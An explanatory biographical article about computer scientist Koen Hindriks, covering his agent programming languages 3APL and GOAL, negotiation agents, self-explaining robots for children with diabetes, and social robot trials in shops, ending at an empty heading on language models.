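# Koen Hindriks: from agent programming languages to Social AI

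## Career, posts and collaborators

Koen V. Hindriks (born 1971) is a Dutch computer scientist. He is professor of Social Artificial Intelligence at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, where he heads the Social AI Lab. Computer scientists know him mainly for 3APL and GOAL, two languages for programming agents, which are programs or robots that choose their own actions based on beliefs and goals. In his later work, he studies how people, often pupils or patients, interact with such machines, usually by talking to them. He calls this field Social AI, a term that covers conversational agents, social robots and other AI systems that interact with people, according to his VU Amsterdam staff profile, *prof. dr. Koen Hindriks*. In January 2026 the newspaper de Volkskrant interviewed him about humanoid household robots, of which he is rather sceptical, as VU Amsterdam reported in *The household robots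 are coming* (2026).

### Groningen, Utrecht and Toronto

Hindriks took a master's degree in computing science at the University of Groningen and a doctorate at Utrecht University, according to *Koen V. Hindriks*, a profile page from his years at Delft University of Technology. The short career timeline in *Hello, SIR*, his slides for a VU course on socially intelligent robots, begins with the PhD in 1996. He spent part of the doctorate at the University of Toronto, according to *Koen Hindriks* (2016), a participant profile for the programming conference Onward! 2016. The profile gives no dates for the stay.

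Hindriks's thesis, *Agent programming languages* (2001), is dated 5 February 2001 in Utrecht's record, which lists John-Jules Meyer, Frank de Boer and Wiebe van der Hoek as his advisers. He worked with all three on agent programming, and the thesis contains the designs of both 3APL and GOAL. In 2014 Meyer sat on the doctoral committee of one of Hindriks's students in Delft.

The thesis starts with the idea of an agent as a personal assistant that takes over routine jobs such as searching the internet or scheduling meetings. Scheduling shows how an agent differs from an ordinary program. A calendar program stores the appointments its user types in, while a scheduling agent has a goal (these four people meet before Friday) and beliefs (who is free when), and works out whom to ask and what to propose. If somebody cancels, the agent updates its beliefs, keeps the goal and tries something else.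 TU Delft uses the term "cognitive agent" for software of this kind, which chooses its actions based on a mental state made up of knowledge, beliefs and goals. "Mental state" is a technical term for this stored information and does not imply consciousness.

If each of the four people has their own agent, the agents form a multi-agent system, in which several agents act in one environment and must coordinate, compete or bargain. The agents can also be robots that search a disaster site as a team, and Hindriks later supervised research on such teams.

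In 2001, Hindriks complained that people built agents ad hoc, without a proper theory. As a remedy, he proposed two languages whose basic concepts (knowledge, goals, plans, capabilities) match the way people ordinarily explain what somebody does. Much of his later career depends on that choice, because a person has some hope of following a program written in terms of beliefs and goals.

### Consultancy and the move to Delft

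According to his own timeline, Hindriks was already a consultant in 2000, the year before the date on his thesis. Amsterdam Data Science's *Inaugural Lecture* (2019), an announcement with a short biography, names the firm as Accenture and describes his job as project manager. No reliable source gives the years he spent there, so it is unclear whether he stayed until 2005, when his timeline next lists an assistant professorship in artificial intelligence. It is also unclear which university employed him in 2005.

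Hindriks dates his time at TU Delft, as assistant and then associate professor of Interactive Intelligence, from 2006. *Multi-issue negotiation* (Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov, 2006), presented at a workshop in Edinburgh that September, supports this date, as TU Delft's repository files it under the university's Man-Machine Interaction section. The date of his promotion to associate professor is missing, but he held that rank by 2016, when he appeared in the Onward! 2016 programme.

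Catholijn Jonker, a co-author of that 2006 paper, became his main partner in negotiation research. Together they supervised Tim Baarslag's doctorate, which was part of a project on software that helps a person bargain (TU Delft, *Pocket Negotiator*). The title page of Baarslag's thesis, *What to Bid and When to Stop* (2014), lists Jonker as promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate, and Hindriks as copromotor. Baarslag graduated cum laude.

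In *Negotiating Agents*, a survey article from the same collaboration, Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues (2012) wanted to divide the work of a negotiation so that human and agent make up for each other's weaknesses, an idea Hindriks later defended in public. They argued that people are better at reading the context and both sides' emotions. Joost Broekens, one of the four authors, works in affective computing, the study of systems that recognise, model or express emotion. He later went into business with Hindriks.

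Birna van Riemsdijk worked with Hindriks on the agent programming language GOAL during his years at Delft. Their work included research on how programmers use the language in practice.

The thesis topics of the doctoral students whom TU Delft lists under Hindriks's name were already shifting from negotiation towards machines that interact with people before he held a chair with the word "social" in its title. The first three to finish, Dmytro Tykhonov (2010), Wietske Visser (2012) and Baarslag (2014), all wrote about negotiation or how to represent a negotiator's preferences. In 2015 Changyun Wei completed a thesis on teams of cooperating robots and Junchao Xu one on the body language of humanoid robots. Of the later students, Vincent Koeman and Frank Kaptein worked on agents and robots that explain themselves, and Rosemarijn Looije studied robots for children with diabetes.

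Mark Neerincx, also a professor in Delft, worked with him on this last group of topics. Their joint papers deal with children and robots, including how the two get acquainted and whether a robot can teach young cancer patients about sleep.

### Awards and offices

TU Delft lists eight awards for Hindriks. Three are for the best paper by a PhD student, at the Benelux AI conference BNAIC in 1996 and at the agent workshop ATAL in 1998 and 2000. He received a System Innovation Award in 2008 at a workshop on cooperative information agents in Prague, and best-paper awards at international conferences in Nagoya (2009), Valencia (2010) and Atlanta (2013). The eighth is first place in the 2011 Multi-Agent Programming Contest, where teams' agent programs compete against each other, so it reflects how well software performed rather than how reviewers judged a paper.

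Hindriks co-organised a Dagstuhl seminar on engineering multi-agent systems in 2012, chaired the programme of BNAIC in 2013 and helped run the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition each year from 2010 to 2013.

His most visible office was chair of the BNVKI, the Benelux Association for Artificial Intelligence. Its *Benelux AI Newsletter Spring 2017* (2017) prints the minutes of a general assembly he opened as chair in late 2016, and still lists him as chair. No source gives the start or end of his term. Two members of his board have since held the office: Tibor Bosse, his vice-chair, according to EurAI's *BNVKI*, and Tom Lenaerts, according to VUB, the Dutch-language university in Brussels. The association is modest, with regular members paying 20 euros a year in 2017 and about 30 of them attending the assembly.

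### Interactive Robotics

On 24 August 2016, while still in Delft, Hindriks launched a spin-off company, Interactive Robotics. Amsterdam Data Science describes the company's products as software for controlling social robots and robots that teach schoolchildren what current robot technology can and cannot do.

In slides for his students, Hindriks defines a social robot as one that can engage in social interaction with a human user. He splits social interaction into two aspects: engagement, which is whether the robot holds a person's attention and interest, and co-regulation, which is how well the two coordinate what they do. A robot arm that works safely beside a person would not count as social by this definition. A robot that talks may still be bad at social interaction. Hindriks gives the example of children who think aloud while they solve a sum, so that a robot listening for the answer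 has to pick it out from everything else they say. He asks the students whether a social robot also needs a personality or must recognise emotions.

Interactive Robotics used Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid robot built by another manufacturer, in its work with schools. Hindriks told Innovation Origins that the company had adapted Nao for the classroom (*This is how science is going to make the robot more social*, 2020). TU Delft identifies Hindriks as the company's chief executive and says lessons with Nao included vocabulary practice and quizzes about healthy eating.

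Hindriks and Broekens are both on record as founders. VU Amsterdam's *Machines with social skills* calls Hindriks "one of the founders", and his own timeline lists him as co-founder, CEO and CIO. The profile page *Joost Broekens* lists Broekens as co-founder and chief technology officer, and as an assistant professor in Leiden. It is not clear whether there were other founders.

The court in The Hague declared Interactive Robotics B.V. bankrupt on 31 December 2024, a little over eight years after the launch. *Bankruptcy Interactive Robotics B.V* (2025), an entry on FaillissementsDossier.nl, a private site that tracks Dutch insolvencies, gives the case number and names the trustee, K.S.L. van Vliet, who filed first reports a month later. The entry does not give the cause of the failure or the outcome of the proceedings, so the bankruptcy on its own is weak evidence about demand for robots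 in schools.

### The VU chair

Hindriks dates his VU professorship to 2018, but no source gives the day or month. He held the chair by 14 January 2019, when he signed *Statement Rondetafelgesprek Drones en Killer Robots* (Hindriks, 2019), a paper for a round table on military drones, as VU professor of artificial intelligence. Press coverage in May 2020 still used the title "Artificial Intelligence". His timeline lists "Professor Social AI" from 2018 onwards, which may apply the current title retroactively.

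He gave his inaugural lecture, "De Robot Dialogen" (The Robot Dialogues), in the VU's main hall on 4 October 2019. He started from the idea that people have always talked to animals and machines without getting an answer, and that progress in AI had begun to make these conversations two-way. The announcement by Amsterdam Data Science lists the questions he meant to take up, including whether talk with a robot will ever compare with human conversation and how to measure its quality. The most pointed question is how much it matters that a robot actually understands what people say to it. A designer who cares only about a pleasant exchange could answer "not much", but the question had more bearing on Hindriks's own work, since he had spent twenty years giving agents explicit beliefs.

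Hindriks's earlier work on agents carried over into his later research. VU Amsterdam quotes him as building socially aware machines with cognitive agent technology and dual process theory, which separates quick intuition from slow, deliberate reasoning. His stated aim there is a general "Personal Interactive Assistant" that could run on anything from a robot to a phone. The agent in his 2001 thesis was also a personal assistant, but the new one should also understand people and be easy to deal with. He also takes part in Hybrid Intelligence, a large Dutch research programme on combining human and machine intelligence.

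His closest collaborator at the VU is Mike Ligthart, who started as his doctoral student in Delft, working on a companion robot for children with cancer, and received his PhD in 2022. Ligthart studies how a child's relationship with a robot forms and holds up over repeated meetings. VU Amsterdam's *Social AI team* now lists him as an assistant professor in the group that Hindriks heads, alongside Kim Baraka, Jiahuan Pei and ten PhD students. According to VU Amsterdam's project register, Hindriks was principal investigator on their joint projects of 2019 to 2021 and 2021 to 2023, while Ligthart led the one that ran from September 2024 to August 2026, with Hindriks as a project researcher.

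Dutch universities publish their professors' outside positions. VU Amsterdam lists two for Hindriks, both from 1 November 2018: speaker for Speakers Academy in Amsterdam and director of Ex Machina in Utrecht. The list does not include Interactive Robotics.

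## Programming agents with beliefs and goals: 3APL and GOAL

Hindriks found that agent programming lacked a theory, so he gave both 3APL and GOAL an exact semantics, which defines what each statement in a program does to the agent's state. Without such a semantics, "belief" and "goal" are only suggestive names for stored data, and nobody can prove how an agent will behave.

Hindriks published 3APL (pronounced "triple-a-p-l"), the first of the two languages, in 1999. He and his colleagues, including De Boer, described it in *Agent Programming in 3APL*. The language combines two older styles of programming. It takes sequences and recursive procedures from imperative programming, where a program is a series of commands. It also takes from logic programming the idea that a program answers a question by deriving the answer from stored facts. Hindriks and his colleagues expected this combination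 to make complex systems easier to design, but they presented that as an assumption.

### How a 3APL agent rewrites its plans

A 3APL agent has a belief base, which holds logical sentences about its world, and a goal base. The goals in it are mostly procedural goals, in other words plans: actions, tests and subtasks in sequence, sometimes with alternatives. The agent also has a fixed set of basic actions, which change its beliefs, and a fixed set of practical reasoning rules. A rule has this form:

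π_h ← φ | π_b

The head π_h and the body π_b are plans, and the guard φ is a condition on the agent's beliefs. If the start of the agent's current plan matches the head and the guard follows from its beliefs, the agent may replace that part of the plan with the body. It then carries out an action and the cycle starts again.

d'Inverno, Hindriks and Luck, in *A Formal Architecture for the 3APL Agent Programming Language*, give the example of an agent that keeps its user's diary. Its current plan has three steps: enter a train journey at 9:30 on 5 May, enter a one-hour meeting in Amsterdam at 10:00, then start on a new scheduling task. The agent believes that the hour from 10:00 is not free. It has a rule for this situation, which in ordinary words comes to:

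- Head: do X, then enter an activity in the diary at a certain time.
- Guard: that time is not free.
- Body: find another time for the activity.

X is a variable that can stand for any part of a plan. Here it matches the train journey, and the activity matches the meeting. The agent therefore replaces both steps with "find another time for the meeting" and keeps the new scheduling task. Dropping the train journey makes sense because the user no longer needs to be in Amsterdam at 10:00.

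This is a failure rule. 3APL also has plan rules, which supply a plan for a subtask, and optimisation rules, which replace a plan with a better one. Reactive rules have no head and add a new plan whenever their guard holds.

Hindriks considered agents' ability to revise their own plans one of 3APL's unique features and described such agents as self-modifying programs. Later versions of 3APL dropped this feature, removing the rules for changing an agent's intentions while it runs, according to *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020), which Hindriks co-wrote.

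### Why plans were not enough

A 3APL plan can contain a subtask such as "achieve: meeting scheduled". In the specification by d'Inverno and colleagues, this subtask works like a procedure call, although it looks like a description of a state the agent wants to reach. A rule replaces the subtask with a plan, and the agent carries out the plan. Unless the programmer adds a test, the agent never checks whether the meeting is in the diary.

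*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, pointed out that other languages had the same problem. Logicians had developed modal logics for agents, with operators for "the agent believes that" and "the agent has the goal that". In these logics a goal is declarative, meaning that it describes a state and leaves open how to reach it. The programming languages of the time had only plans made up of actions, called commitments in AGENT-0, intentions in AgentSpeak and goals in 3APL. The goals in the logics therefore had no counterpart in the programs, so nobody could use the logics to verify agents written in these languages.

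### Mental states in GOAL

GOAL (Goal-Oriented Agent Language) was their answer. The mental state of a GOAL agent is a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is the set of its beliefs and Γ the set of its goals. Both contain sentences of the same logical language. The beliefs must be consistent, and every goal γ in Γ has to meet these conditions:

- Σ does not entail γ, so the agent does not already believe that it has reached the goal.
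- γ does not contradict itself.
- Whatever γ entails is also a goal, as long as it meets the first two conditions.

Because of the last condition, an agent with the goal "p and q" also has the separate goals p and q, until it believes one of them is true. The reverse does not hold. An agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies without having the goal of being in both places at once.

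GOAL thus allows an agent to have conflicting goals. This is reasonable when the agent can reach them one after the other. Blind commitment, explained below, helps because the agent drops the goal of being home once it has been home, and is then free to go out. But GOAL does not check whether goals conflict, so the programmer has to make sure the agent does not keep undoing its own work.

An agent acts through conditional actions of the form φ → do(a), where φ is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a is an action. If φ holds and the action is possible, the agent may perform it. Often several actions qualify, and GOAL does not specify which one the agent performs. A reader of the program can see the purpose of an action in the part of φ that mentions a goal.

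De Boer and colleagues gave the language one built-in rule for dropping goals, blind commitment, under which an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved it. After each ordinary action, the agent updates Σ and then removes from Γ every goal that Σ now entails.

Programmers can also change goals directly. The action adopt(φ) adds φ as a goal, provided φ is consistent and the agent does not already believe it. The action drop(φ) removes every goal that entails φ. Without drop, an agent that wants to buy an unobtainable book would never give up that goal, because blind commitment applies even to goals that cannot be achieved.

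### The shopping agent

In the paper's example, an agent buys two books for its user from a web shop, Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Both philosophers influenced agent programming. Dennett wrote about treating a system as having beliefs and desires, and Bratman about how intentions guide what people do.

The agent starts with a single goal, to have bought both books, and believes that it is on its user's home page. It also believes that it cannot be on two web pages at once. It has four conditional actions:

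1. If it is on the user's home page or the shopping cart page and has the goal of having bought a book, it may go to the shop's main page.
2. If it is on the main page and has the goal of having bought a book that it does not believe to be in the cart, it may search for that book.
3. If it is on the page of a book that it has the goal of having bought, it may put the book in the cart.
4. If a book that it has the goal of having bought is in the cart, it may pay. Paying is only possible on the cart page.

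In the table below, D stands for "the agent has bought Dennett's book" and B for "the agent has bought Bratman's book".

| Action | Beliefs afterwards | Goals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | On the user's home page | D and B together; D; B |
| Go to the shop | On the main page | D and B together; D; B |
| Search for Dennett | On the page of Dennett's book | D and B together; D; B |
| Put Dennett in the cart | Dennett in the cart; on the cart page | D and B together; D; B |
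| Pay | D is true; on the main page | D and B together; B |

The agent has the separate goals D and B from the start because the joint goal entails them. When the agent pays for the first book, it comes to believe D, so blind commitment removes the goal D. The joint goal stays because believing D is not enough to conclude that both D and B are true. The goal B also stays, and the agent then searches for Bratman. Once it has paid for that book, it drops both B and the joint goal.

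The joint goal also matters if an agent of this kind discovers, before it has bought both books, that its order for Dennett has fallen through. It would stop believing D, and D would become a goal again because the joint goal was still there. If the agent had already bought both books, no goal would be left to make D a goal again.

The program does not fix the order of the purchases, so the agent can start with Bratman's book, or collect both books in the cart and pay once.

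### What the authors proved about the agent

To reason about such programs, de Boer and colleagues used Hoare triples, statements of the form {φ} a {ψ}: if φ holds before action a, then ψ holds after it. For example, if the agent is on the main page and searches for Dennett, it will then be on the page of Dennett's book. The programmer has to specify only how each action changes beliefs. The effects on goals follow from general rules, of which the most important is

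{Gφ} a {Bφ ∨ Gφ}

G stands for "has the goal that" and B for "believes that". The formula expresses blind commitment, which means that after any action except a drop, an agent that had the goal φ either believes φ or still has φ as a goal. The paper also shows how to derive claims about whole runs of an agent from triples about single actions. This saves a lot of work, because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with the size of the program.

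They stated that the shopping agent, from its starting position, will eventually believe that it has bought both books, assuming it does not forever ignore an action that remains possible.

The theorem is about the agent's beliefs, and the authors wrote "or believing to have bought". Whether the books are actually on their way depends on whether the programmer described the actions accurately, and here the description assumes that paying always succeeds. If the payment fails without an error message, the agent still believes it has bought the books and drops the goal. An agent programmer therefore has to be careful about how the agent comes to believe that an action succeeded, for instance by making it wait for an order confirmation.

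The example also contains a mistake, at least as printed. Suppose the agent has bought Dennett and has just put Bratman in the cart. It may now pay, but the first conditional action also allows it to go back to the main page, since it still has the goal of having bought Bratman. If it goes back, it can't search for Bratman, because the book is already in the cart, and it can't pay, because it has no way to return to the cart page. The assumption about ignored actions does not help, because no action is possible any more.

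The published proof has seven steps, of which only the first is worked out and the rest are left to the reader. The seventh fails because it requires the agent to stay on the cart page until it pays. A simple repair is to let the agent leave the cart page only to look for a book that is not yet in the cart. The mistake does not undermine the proof method, since checking the seventh step against all four conditional actions would have exposed it. But it shows how easily an error in a hand-made proof can be overlooked, even when the program has only four lines.

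### From a paper language to a teaching platform

The first version of GOAL was propositional, which means that its formal language had no variables. In the shopping program, "book" was only an abbreviation for the two titles. This version of GOAL also had no plans, and an agent could not have the goal of finding something out, because the logic did not allow a belief inside a goal.

By 2009 GOAL had become a much more practical language. In *Programming Rational Agents in GOAL*, Hindriks (2009) used the logic programming language Prolog for beliefs and goals, which introduced variables. He also added messages between agents and modules, which let an agent focus on some of its goals.

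His main example was the Blocks World, a classic AI exercise in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The program needs only two rules for choosing actions. The first allows the agent to move a block onto another if the goal requires it there and everything underneath is already in place. The second allows it to move a misplaced block to the table. Neither rule mentions a particular block, so a programmer can set a new puzzle by changing the beliefs and goals without changing the rules. This is probably the best argument for declarative goals in his work on GOAL, because a plan for one arrangement of blocks would be useless for most others.

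The GOAL home page offers teaching materials for bachelor's and master's courses. It also lists environments in which agents can act, including the Blocks World, a traffic simulator and the strategy game StarCraft. Programmers work in Eclipse, a widely used program for writing software. Koeman developed the GOAL tools for Eclipse in his master's thesis at Delft, *A fully integrated development environment for GOAL in Eclipse*. The GOAL download page offers a stable and a beta version.

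Vincent Koeman then wrote his doctoral thesis, *Tools for Developing Cognitive Agents* (Koeman, 2019), on finding mistakes in agent programs, with Hindriks and Catholijn Jonker as promotors. He explained that agents are harder to debug than ordinary programs because they run through their own decision cycle and their surroundings do not always respond in the same way, so a programmer may not see the same error twice. He designed tools for noticing that an agent misbehaves and for locating the cause, and evaluated each with hundreds of agent programmers, mostly novices. That is a large sample for research on programming tools, though we learn more from it about students than about experienced developers. Programs made of beliefs and goals may be easier to read than other programs, but people still need help to find out why an agent did the wrong thing, which casts some doubt on the hope that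 such programs would be easy to understand.

### Model checking and vGOAL

A model checker is a program that explores the states another program can reach and reports any violation of a stated requirement. It could have found the dead end in the shopping example automatically. Several research groups have applied the technique to GOAL, but Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, found serious limits in the earlier work. AJPF, a general tool for agent languages, covered GOAL but needed nine hours to verify a property that another model checker, SPIN, verified in 65 seconds. Other methods handled only single agents.

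Yi Yang and Tom Holvoet, of KU Leuven in Belgium, work with vGOAL, an extension of GOAL for systems where safety matters. A vGOAL program includes safety requirements and can state how likely each action is to succeed. Their software translates the program into input for two existing model checkers, one that checks what can or must happen and one that calculates probabilities. They tested the method on a real logistics system with three mobile robots.

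A vGOAL agent has a queue of goal sets and pursues only the first, whereas an agent in the original GOAL may work towards any of its goals at any time. This restriction helps keep the number of states manageable. It makes the agent less flexible, but it also avoids many of the conflicts between goals that GOAL leaves to the programmer.

vGOAL is good evidence that Hindriks's approach can support the verification he wanted in 2001, since other researchers have used it on physical robots. It does not remove the difficulty with false beliefs. A model checker also works from a description of the actions, and if that description is wrong, the robot can still fail after passing every check.

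### Programmed agents and trained agents

By 2020 the main competitor of agent programming was machine learning. Bordini and colleagues replied to the claim that developers would soon train intelligent systems instead of programming them. They argued that users can understand a program made of beliefs, goals and plans and that developers can verify it, while a trained system's behaviour is often opaque. They wanted to use learning for some behaviours and programming for others, perhaps the supervisory ones.

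They acknowledged that languages of this type mostly choose between plans a developer has written in advance and cannot generate new ones while the agent runs. Agents built on large language models, which became common only after the article appeared, can do this. But these agents have no belief base or goal base from which to prove what they will do, so the argument about verification still applies to them.

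GOAL fits the argument less well than some other languages. The article calls explicit intentions, the courses of action an agent has committed itself to, critical to making its behaviour intelligible, but GOAL agents have none. To keep the decision cycle simple, they select an action, complete it and choose again. A user can therefore see which goal an action serves but has less information for predicting the next action. In 2009 Hindriks suggested that modules could serve as intentions, but the 2020 article acknowledges that they work differently from intentions in the classic sense.

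Two years later he simplified further with Marbel, which *Programming Marbel Agents* (Hindriks, 2022) introduced as a successor to GOAL. A Marbel agent has one database, which no longer separates knowledge from beliefs, and the language "does not support goals". Hindriks presents this as a simplification, and Marbel is still used for the same kind of student assignments, so he evidently no longer considered built-in declarative goals essential in an agent programming language.

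The programs still have goals, however. In one of the guide's first exercises, an agent has to print "Hello, world!" ten times. The programmer passes the number ten to the agent's decision module as a parameter, which the guide describes as setting a goal, and the agent has to count the lines it has printed. GOAL's built-in link between beliefs and goals would have removed the goal once the agent believed it had printed all ten. In Marbel, the programmer has to write the check that determines when the agent stops.

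## Negotiating agents, self-explaining robots and robots for children and shoppers

The shopping agent that Hindriks and his colleagues wrote in GOAL did not have to negotiate, because web shops have fixed prices. In Delft he moved on to agents that deal with someone who wants something different, or who needs to understand what the agent is doing. This work required experiments, because a proof can show whether a program will come to believe it has reached its goals, but not whether a person will follow its advice or want to talk to it again.

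### What to offer and when to accept

The Pocket Negotiator project, subtitled "synergy between man and machine", aimed to give a human negotiator a software adviser. TU Delft lists two PhD students on it: Wietske Visser, who worked on how to represent what the user wants, and Tim Baarslag, who worked on bidding strategies. Representing what the user wants is hard because few people can put a number on how much more they care about salary than about holidays, so Hindriks was interested in qualitative preferences ("this matters more to me than that") as well as numerical ones.

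Once the preferences are numbers, an agent can calculate with them. Suppose a job applicant and an employer bargain over a monthly salary of 3,000, 3,500 or 4,000 euros and over zero, one or two days a week of working from home. A common way to value a deal is to score each issue from 0 (worst option) to 1 (best option) and add up the scores by weight:

U(deal) = w₁ × salary score + w₂ × home-working score

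The applicant wants a higher salary and more home working, and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The employer wants less of both but cares mostly about having people in the office, so its weights are 0.3 and 0.7.

| Deal | Value to applicant | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 euros, two days | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4,000 euros, no days | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3,500 euros, two days | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 3,500 euros, one day | 0.50 | 0.50 |

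If they meet halfway on both issues, each side gets 0.5. Both do better if the applicant gives up home working in return for the higher salary. But neither side knows the other's weights, so their agents have to find this deal by exchanging offers.

Baarslag's thesis, *What to Bid and When to Stop*, divides an agent's task into bidding, modelling the opponent and accepting. In bidding, the agent decides how much value to hold out for. It usually starts high and lowers its target as the deadline approaches. It gives value away if it lowers the target too quickly, and may get no deal if it lowers it too slowly.

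Suppose the applicant's agent is now willing to settle for about 0.65. It can propose 4,000 euros without home working or 3,500 euros with two days. These are almost equally good for the applicant, but the employer is far more likely to accept the first. To recognize this, the agent needs a model of its opponent. If the employer keeps raising its salary offer but never offers a day at home, home working probably matters more to the employer than salary, though the employer may be bluffing.

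The agent must also decide when to accept. A simple rule is to accept any offer that is at least as good as the one it was about to make. Baarslag also used the theory of optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop waiting for something better. In the simplest case, offers arrive at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the agent cannot return to an offer it has refused. If it never accepts, it gets nothing. Let vₙ be what the agent can expect if n offers are still to come. Then v₀ = 0 and

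vₙ₊₁ = ½ + ½vₙ²

If one offer is still to come, the agent can expect 0.5 on average by waiting, so it should refuse anything lower. This threshold rises to about 0.70 with three offers to come and about 0.86 with ten. Real opponents do not bid at random, so whether the agent should accept depends on what it expects its opponent to do next.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which Hindriks co-organised from 2010 to 2013, had programs by different designers bargain with each other under the same rules. This is a useful test because a strategy that beats its designer's own practice opponents may do badly against unfamiliar ones. Hindriks stayed involved afterwards, and TU Delft lists him as a co-author of the report on the 2015 competition and of a survey of opponent modelling. But the competition could not show whether such an agent helps a person, since a human user may give it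 the wrong preference weights or ignore good advice.

In TRADR, a European project on robots that assist in disasters, people and robots were on the same side, so they had to coordinate rather than bargain. Two of Hindriks's PhD students on the project, Timea Bagosi and Elie Saad, worked on ontologies for team decisions. An ontology defines a shared set of terms, so that "blocked entrance" in one robot's report means the same to everyone on the team. A third student, Chris Rozemuller, studied how search and rescue robots cooperate.

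### Robots that explain themselves

Because GOAL is built on the concepts people use to explain behaviour, a GOAL agent should be able to explain its own actions in the same terms. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a project description on the GOAL website, made this point and mentioned two uses: explaining events to players of serious games and finding errors in agent programs.

An agent often has several beliefs and goals behind one action, and a good explanation is short. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, therefore tested whether people would rather hear a belief or a goal. Hindriks was one of the four authors. They worked with 19 children aged 8 to 11 who had type 1 diabetes and 19 parents at a diabetes camp. A Nao robot described nine things it had done to help a fictional boy called Jimmy, and gave two explanations for each. For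 example, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low:

- Belief: Jimmy does not yet know how to correct his blood sugar.
- Goal: I want to teach Jimmy how to cope with low blood sugar.

The participants chose the explanation that best helped them understand the action. Both children and adults preferred goals. The median child chose the goal in six of the nine cases and the median adult in seven, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.042).

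The study measured only people's preferences, not whether they understood the robot better or trusted it more. In his thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) also warned against concluding that goals are always the better explanation. In earlier studies by others, people who knew the subject had preferred goals, while laypeople had preferred beliefs, and the families at the camp knew a lot about diabetes.

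A later experiment in the thesis, with Hindriks as one of the supervisors, is more important because it measured what children did over two and a half to three months. It was part of PAL, a European project that developed a robot and a tablet app for children with diabetes. Forty-eight children aged 6 to 14 took part, and Kaptein analysed data from 47. At home they used a virtual version of the Nao, which listed four tasks and recommended the top one. Sometimes it gave a reason ("I want you to learn..."), sometimes an emotional one ("It would make me happy if you learn...") and sometimes none.

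The children followed 23% of the recommendations without an explanation and only 9% of those with one, although Kaptein had expected explanations to motivate them. The difference was significant (p = 0.011), but that test included only 15 children. Explanations had no significant effect on how long the children played a quiz or how often they asked for another tip. Only three children asked for an explanation in both styles.

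It is not clear why explanations backfired. Kaptein suggested that the children may not have read the longer texts and so picked a task at random. This does not fit the numbers very well, because somebody who picks one of four tasks at random will choose the top one a quarter of the time. It could still be right if children often closed the list without choosing anything. He also suggested that they may have felt they already knew what the task would teach, or that being told why they should practise made them stubborn. If they thought they knew it already, the explanation helped them choose something more useful. The app may also have given poor reasons, because when a task served several learning goals, it picked one of them at random.

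Either way, the result weakens the case for agents routinely explaining themselves. Even a short, true explanation in the form people say they prefer can make them less likely to follow the advice.

Kaptein and Hindriks also looked at emotions, because people who watched films of a robot in a distressing situation often used emotions to explain its behaviour. With Broekens and Neerincx, they added a store of emotions, Υ, to an agent's beliefs and goals, so that its mental state became ⟨Σ, Γ, Υ⟩. The agent computes its emotions automatically whenever its beliefs or goals change. The underlying theory has only seven emotions and cannot handle gratitude or remorse, for instance. The emotional explanations in the PAL app were simpler still, as they only used different stock phrases.

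### The Social AI programme in Amsterdam

At the VU, Hindriks made interaction his main subject. He told the technology news site IO+ that his group studies how people communicate and then tries to teach that to machines. According to VU Amsterdam, the central design task is a Social Interaction Architecture, the software behind the planned Personal Interactive Assistant. Hindriks takes the division between intuition and reasoning from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In a robot, the quick, intuitive part might turn it towards a speaker, and the slow, reasoning part might choose what to talk about next.

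Much of the group's work has been with children, including the two 2022 papers with Neerincx, one on how a child and a robot get acquainted and one on teaching young cancer patients about sleep. Kelly van Bindsbergen and colleagues carried out the sleep study at an outpatient clinic, and TU Delft lists its subtitle as "Feasibility, Experiences, and Preliminary Effectiveness". A study of that kind can show that such lessons are practical in a clinic, but a larger controlled trial is needed to establish that the robot improves children's sleep.

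The group also tested robots in shops, where it is easier to see whether people want what the robot offers. Hindriks, van de Sanden and colleagues (2024) described a trial at a Jumbo supermarket in Amsterdam in *Waarom hebben sociale robots in de supermarkt (nog) geen succes als wijnadviseur?* ("Why are social robots in the supermarket not (yet) a success as wine advisers?"). For three weeks, a Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid robot with a touchscreen on its chest, stood next to the wine. It asked customers about their taste and budget and recommended three bottles.

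The researchers observed 1,396 customers, of whom 265 used the robot. The 131 who filled in a questionnaire were positive, with an average score of 3.81 out of 5. They rated the robot as useful (3.77) and trustworthy (3.94), but less easy to talk to (3.31).

But 151 of the 222 customers who bought wine had walked past the robot without stopping, and only 44 had used it. About 17% of the robot's users bought wine, compared with about 28% of the people who walked past. Customers decided for themselves whether to use the robot, so these figures don't show that it put anybody off buying, but they do suggest that it mostly attracted people who were curious about robots. Reimann, van de Graaf and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect*, the scholarly paper on the trial, and noted that groups used the robot more than individuals did.

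The trial measured use and liking, and found no benefit to the shop. Hindriks and colleagues still thought a robot could work as a wine adviser in a larger supermarket. In this small shop, many customers bought their usual bottle or the cheapest one. The researchers also suspected that people prefer human advice on matters of taste, and reported that people responded better to robots that advised on practical products. In one such trial, at a garden centre, van de Sanden, Verhagen and colleagues studied the attitudes of 224 participants towards a robot that advised on potting soil. Their paper, *How perceived fit affects customers’ satisfaction of in-store social robot advice*, also provides evidence about satisfaction. The wider project ran in ten Dutch stores from June 2023 to January 2026, according to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *The added value of social robots in retail*.

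A robot's novelty wears off, so it also needs to be good company. This is one reason for roboticists to work with theatre and dance makers, whose job is to hold an audience's attention. In the Dramaturgy for Devices project, these makers help roboticists design how robots behave and communicate. Maaike Bleeker of Utrecht University leads the project, and Hindriks, Ligthart and Anita Vrins take part for the VU. According to VU Amsterdam's *Dramaturgy for Devices* (2024), four PhD students at four Dutch universities started in October 2024, and the public can attend some of the experiments over four years. One of the first experiments was *Spot x Kafka*, a theatre piece with a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot.

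### What language models changed

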